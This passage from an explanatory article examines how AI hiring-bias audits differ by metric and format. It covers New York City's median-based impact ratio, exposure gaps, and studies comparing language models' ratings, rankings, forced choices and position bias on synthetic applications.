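Half of all applicants are above the median (if nobody ties), so the scoring rate depends only on how many of each group's members are in the top half of the list. It therefore measures only position, with a single cut-off, even though it is calculated from scores. In both the close list and the wide list, all the men and none of the women are above the median, so the women's ratio is 0. In the alternating list the ratio is 0.5, and it remains 0.5 under the 0.05 penalty that halved the women's chance of an interview.

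The city's first draft did use the size of the scores, by comparing the groups' averages (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, *Local Law 144*, 2023). The women's ratio would have been 0.96 for the close list and 0.02 for the wide one. However, a ratio of averages needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and Filippi and colleagues found that the ratio consistently understated bias. In one set of real scores, black candidates had a ratio of 0.84 by averages but 0.72 by the median rule.

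Filippi and colleagues, who work for the company Holistic AI, show that the median rule can also miss large differences. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 5 in the first group and 15 in the second. Half of each group is above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1. But about 16% of the second group would pass a cut-off of 65, compared with about 0.1% of the first. The raw Wasserstein gap would detect some difference, at about 0.08 of the range on a scale from 0 to 100.

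Few employers take the top half of their applicants. In a comment on DCWP's rule page, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, or about 29 per position. If the two groups in the example were equally large, almost everyone in the top-scoring 1/29 of applicants would come from the second group.

Filippi and colleagues also examined the scores that ten models gave 77,460 real candidates. The recruitment company passed anyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. Testing sex and ethnicity separately gave 20 cases, and the researchers used the four-fifths rule to decide which ratios signalled a problem. The median rule and the actual cut-off gave different results in four cases, and in three of them the median rule missed a problem. One was a near tie, 0.800 against 0.786. In another, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of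 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. The median rule is therefore often a fair guide to a cut-off near the middle, but the published ratio doesn't show when it isn't.

They propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting the average and the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. For black candidates in the model with the 0.72 ratio, that share was only a third. Both measures depend on rank alone, so they can't distinguish the close list from the wide list either.

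*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) defends the city's choice on one point, noting that an auditor can compute an impact ratio without knowing who would have done the job well. For the same reason, an equal ratio can't show that a tool judges qualifications accurately.

### A gap of 0.03 and a gap of 45%

The table applies the measures that need no outcomes to the three lists and adds the exposure gap for comparison.

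| Measure | Close list | Wide list | Alternating list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap, scale from 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Gap standardised by rank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| New York City's ratio for women | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Women's average exposure, compared with men's | 45% less | 45% less | 25% less |

Only the raw gap distinguishes the close list from the wide list, and by that measure the close list is nearly perfect. It also counts as fairer than the alternating list, although women get much less exposure in the close list. Dividing all the score differences in the close list by ten would reduce the raw gap to 0.003 but leave the exposure gap at 45%.

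The close list may also pass measures that use outcomes. If the six scores are accurate probabilities, they are calibrated, and the one pair separated by 0.01 should differ in outcomes by about 0.01. A better model wouldn't give the women more exposure, because ranking by score would still put 0.80 above 0.79.

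## Experiments in which language models both score and rank people

In the examples so far, software has sorted people by score, so the order could leave out a lot of information about the scores but never contradict them. A language model can instead rank people directly, by reading several applications together and writing out an order, which need not match the scores it would have given the same people one at a time. A group could therefore do well in a model's scores and badly in its rankings.

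Researchers test for discrimination with correspondence audits. Originally, they sent employers fictitious applications that were identical except for a name suggesting a particular race or sex, and compared the responses. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe the best-known example, from 2004, in which applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names. When a language model takes the employer's place, researchers can easily submit each application under dozens of names.

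### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Earlier audits of language models had contradicted each other, sometimes about the same model. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) suspected that the results differed because the audits had used different questions. To test this, Lukk gave 14 models the same appeals for financial help in three formats. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked appeals in groups of two, four or five, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

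Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand for help with medical costs, rent or education, using 1.3 million real campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe as a guide. Each appeal had eight versions, with names suggesting each combination of four races and two sexes, for 600 versions in total. Lukk chose the names from a database in which people had rated them, picking ones that sounded about equally competent and hardworking.

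The table compares each minority group with white claimants, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Rated alone, in points | Ranked with others, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black claimants | 0.09 higher (0.05 to 0.14 higher) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic claimants | 0.06 higher (0.02 to 0.11 higher) | 0.044 lower (0.090 lower to 0.002 higher) |
| Asian claimants | 0.05 higher (0.005 to 0.09 higher) | 0.067 lower (0.017 to 0.116 lower) |

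Only Asian claimants clearly gained in one format and lost in the other. Black claimants, who gained most in the ratings, neither gained nor lost in the rankings. All the differences are small. A penalty of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place in every 15 rankings. In a list of four with logarithmic weights, that would lower a claimant's exposure by about 2% of the average, if each place is equally likely to be the one lost.

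The comparison also can't show whether the difference comes from the type of answer or from seeing other people's appeals, because the models rated each person alone but ranked them together.

Lukk used two kinds of groups for the ranking and money tasks. In a transparent group, the appeals were identical except for the names, so the purpose of the test was fairly obvious. In a disguised group, each person also had a different story. Lukk rotated the stories among the races so no race had the better stories overall.

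In transparent groups that varied race or sex, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised groups, it did so in 2% of the race tests and 28% of the sex tests. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. An equal share among four claimants is $2,500, so the $121 gap is about 5% of a share.

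These averages include the size of each model's gap but not its direction, so chance alone would produce some gap once a model stopped splitting the money equally. Part of the increase may therefore be noise.

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may have recognised a test of bias, reacted to a familiar pattern from their training, or treated equal claims equally. Lukk points out that the principle of treating equal claims equally should apply just as much when the comparison is less obvious.

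The reason for someone's hardship mattered far more than their name. People whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves. People who had lost a job through drinking, or had a similar stigmatised problem, received $795 more if they were taking steps to deal with it. These preferences had the same direction in all three formats, with one negligible exception in one model. Other preferences did change direction between formats, but they were very weak.

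### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, using Lukk's 40 names on 12 basic applications in each field. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four. Some groups were placebos, in which the applications differed but all the names came from one race and sex, to show how large a difference chance could produce.

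Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether the result for Black job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

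The rating advantage for Black applicants was smaller than before but may not have disappeared. It was 0.047 points in hiring, about half of Lukk's 0.090, 0.045 in lending, and 0.003 in triage. The intervals for hiring and lending exclude zero before correction. The advantage in hiring ratings didn't carry over into shortlisting, where the rates for Black and white applicants differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

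Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, so Vohra and Ravikiran added equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect as large as a margin set beforehand. For the margins, they used Lukk's largest effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 positions.

For hiring, the data rule out a rating advantage above 0.084 points and a ranking penalty above 0.052 positions. The ranking bound required 3,000 extra rankings (600 new groups of applications, each ranked by all five models), which Vohra and Ravikiran say they added after seeing the first results. The rating results in lending and triage also rule out an advantage of 0.090 points. The ranking results there are inconclusive, because the smallest penalties the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage.

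However, the ranking test's bound of 0.052 comes from comparing Black and white applicants, while the penalty of 0.067 in Lukk's study was for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The job-applicant study gives good evidence against a ranking penalty of 0.067 for Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the group with the clearest reversal in Lukk's study, the interval for the difference between formats runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, which is too wide to exclude a reversal as small as Lukk's.

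Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower, almost the same as before, and Black claimants again got higher ratings. Both intervals include zero, so the replication is tentative, but it suggests that something about the aid appeals may matter.

Another difference is that Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and Lukk's ranking format did not. When the applications in a group differed only in one detail, either a race-typical name or a hobby, the newer models always tied them. Some of Lukk's models also gave equal ranks, despite the rule against it, in 6.8% of the transparent groups that varied race.

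Forcing an order probably explains little of the original reversal, though Vohra and Ravikiran think it may explain part of it. In Lukk's disguised groups, the models almost never tried to tie anyone (0.06% of the tests of race), yet by Vohra and Ravikiran's recalculation the penalty for Asian claimants was 0.075 positions there, compared with 0.050 in the transparent groups. The newer models never tied disguised applications, although they were free to.

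One of the study's own checks shows how easily an uneven assignment of names can create the appearance of bias in an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. But the schedule for this check had accidentally given Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Comparing ratings of the same applications reduced the loss to 0.01.

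### Listing order and forced choices

The clearest effect in the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran's models came from listing order. The application listed first in the prompt ranked 0.11 positions higher than it otherwise would have. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The margin of error is too wide to say that listing order definitely matters more, but its effect is at least about as large as any demographic effect the study measured.

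Both studies rotated the names through the positions in the prompt so that the effect of listing order couldn't be mistaken for racial bias. An employer's software might not do this. If it sends applicants to the model in the order of an earlier ranking, the people already at the top get a further advantage.

Training a model to rank doesn't necessarily remove position bias. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that pick a suitable résumé from a list. A small model without special training did well when the right résumé came first but was badly biased by position overall. Ordinary fine-tuning on such lists left the model highly sensitive to position, although a design made to counter this sensitivity reduced it.

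Listing order matters most when two candidates are otherwise equal and the model has to choose. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the models could not declare a tie, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. Comparisons with Anglo candidates gave a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of cases, and the disparity disappeared.

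In the same study, the models also gave suitability scores from 0 to 100. Any effect of ethnic background common to the models was below 0.13 points. An auditor who saw only these scores would find almost no sign of the severe discrimination that the forced choices alone would suggest.

Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious because the test's format produced it. That is a good reason not to read it as a measure of how much the models prefer Anglo candidates. But an employer whose software forbids ties would still reject candidates based on the forced choices.

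### Head-to-head choices and separate scores

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) also compared the two kinds of judgment, using 18 models and 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. They started with 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. The models compared each version with the original, with ties allowed, and separately scored every résumé from 1 to 100.

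The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was about the same in both tests. It was 6.5 percentage points in the rate of winning comparisons and 6.3 points in the rate of getting the top score for a job. Chinese men came first most often in both, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last.

The results of the scoring and the comparisons matched less closely in the details. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, but Malay women did worst in the scoring. Men scored higher than women in all four ethnic groups. In the comparisons, Chinese and white men still ranked above women of the same ethnicity, but Indian and Malay men ranked below Indian and Malay women. An audit of the comparisons alone would therefore give the wrong idea of how the same models score Indian and Malay women.

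Even the scoring test partly measures position, because Tan and colleagues counted only how often each group reached the highest score for a job. A group that missed it by one point was treated the same as a group that missed it by 30. On average, a group reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs, although all the versions had the same qualifications. The scores may have been much closer than this suggests.

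The added details may also be somewhat relevant to the jobs. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club could suggest technical interest, but they found a similar order of groups in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. In a further check, the versions differed only in the stated language, which none of the jobs required, and all four models tested still chose the Chinese version most often.

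### Judging people one at a time

Audits that present candidates one at a time can still produce different results, because models differ. Gao and colleagues showed 14 models one applicant at a time and asked whether to call that applicant back, using 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants per model. The answers were yes or no, so the study measured decisions, not graded scores.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, called back white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of these differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The other four showed no clear difference. The two applicants in a pair got different answers in only 2% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

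The study includes only one model from 2023, so it can't establish a general trend since then. But it offers another explanation, besides question format, for why older and newer audits disagree.

A small average gap in scores may also be the sum of larger effects that cancel out. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used American population data to create 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and places of residence varied between groups roughly as they do in real life. Models scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then split each gap into the part that came through education and experience, the part that came through names and addresses, and any remaining direct effect of sex or race.

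The analysis covered 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and trait. In six of them, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and roughly cancelled, so the total gap was close to zero. In 53, both qualifications and names or addresses had a significant effect. An average can't show which of these effects an employer could defend as relevant to the job.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found something similar with a different method. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of freelancers and projects, varying skills, experience, prices and names independently. A name suggesting a woman or an Arab man changed the average score very little, but the model weighted the same qualifications differently depending on the group the name suggested.

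### Picking the better candidate

A model can treat names equally without being able to tell good applicants from bad ones, for example by calling every comparison a tie. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested whether models choose the better candidate. They took real job advertisements and created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more.

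The table shows how often four of the nine models picked the better candidate. Each range covers two sets of résumés, written by different models.

| Model | One extra qualification | Three extra qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The models mostly erred by refusing to choose. The typical model picked the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors. Larger and newer models generally did better, and all nine date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better still. Accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average on anonymised real résumés.

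The models also compared equally qualified candidates, for whom the right answer is a tie. For software jobs, GPT-5 called a tie 98% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. When the models had to choose, they picked white men least often overall, though GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally. A model can therefore be good at spotting the better candidate and still favour one group when candidates are equally qualified.

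### Large moves far down the list

Changing a name or a grammatical ending can also move someone far up or down a ranking without affecting whether anyone sees them. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) published 4,019 artificial freelancer profiles. For 669 of them, they made a second version with the same qualifications but with feminine wording changed to masculine, or the reverse. They tested 11 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank profiles by their similarity to a project description.

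In English, where only a few pronouns changed, the twins were less than half a position apart on average. In French, where job titles and adjectives often have a gender, the average difference was 525 positions for one model. Most of this movement happened far below the positions a recruiter would read. With logarithmic weights, falling from position 2,000 to 2,525 reduces exposure by 0.003, compared with 0.369 for falling from first to second.

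The average difference in position is a poor guide to whether recruiters would see different people, so the top of the list needs a separate check. For the model with the 525-position difference, when one French twin reached the top ten, the other did too in only 20% of cases. Another model placed Spanish twins 100 positions apart on average, but whenever one reached the top ten, so did the other.

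In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found different results with score and rank measures on a smaller set of 100 candidates. When they changed details that suggested traits such as sex, age or disability, changes in scores and shortlist places stayed within the audit's limits. Measures of rank change and ranking quality gave borderline warnings, but one of these was for the neutral résumés, which had no such details added, so it can't be evidence of demographic bias.

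### Carrying a verdict from one format to another

When a model ranks people directly instead of sorting them by score, fair rankings are not evidence that its scores are fair, even in a large pool where sorting would have linked the two. Its rankings can also be unfair when its scores are fair, as the forced choices between candidates with nearly equal scores show. An auditor therefore has to test the format the employer uses, including whether the model may declare a tie and the order in which it sees the applicants.

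These experiments don't show that scores and rankings usually disagree. The evidence for an outright reversal between rating and ranking comes mainly from Asian claimants in Lukk's study, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't find one in other fields. Strong preferences carried over between formats much better. Models favoured people with blameless hardships in all of Lukk's formats, and they favoured Chinese men in both of Tan and colleagues' tests. A large gap in one format is therefore a good reason to expect one in the other, but a gap of a few hundredths of a point is little help in predicting the other result.

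Whether such small gaps matter depends on how employers use the output. An advantage of 0.047 points on a scale from 1 to 5 is like giving one applicant in 21 an extra point. The extra points change who gets an interview if they go to people just below the cut-off, but not if they go to people who would have been rejected anyway. Many employers may also be using the same model to make that decision.

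Tests with artificial applications can't show whether a model scores real men and women fairly. Because the artificial applications are identical except for the name, the auditor knows that the candidates deserve the same treatment without seeing how they perform. Real men and women have applications that differ in other ways. If a model gives too little credit to people who return from a career break, and more women than men take one, it will underrate women. Changing the name on a résumé wouldn't reveal this, because the model would underrate a man with the same break just as much. Finding out would require records of how real applicants later did at work, which none of these studies had.
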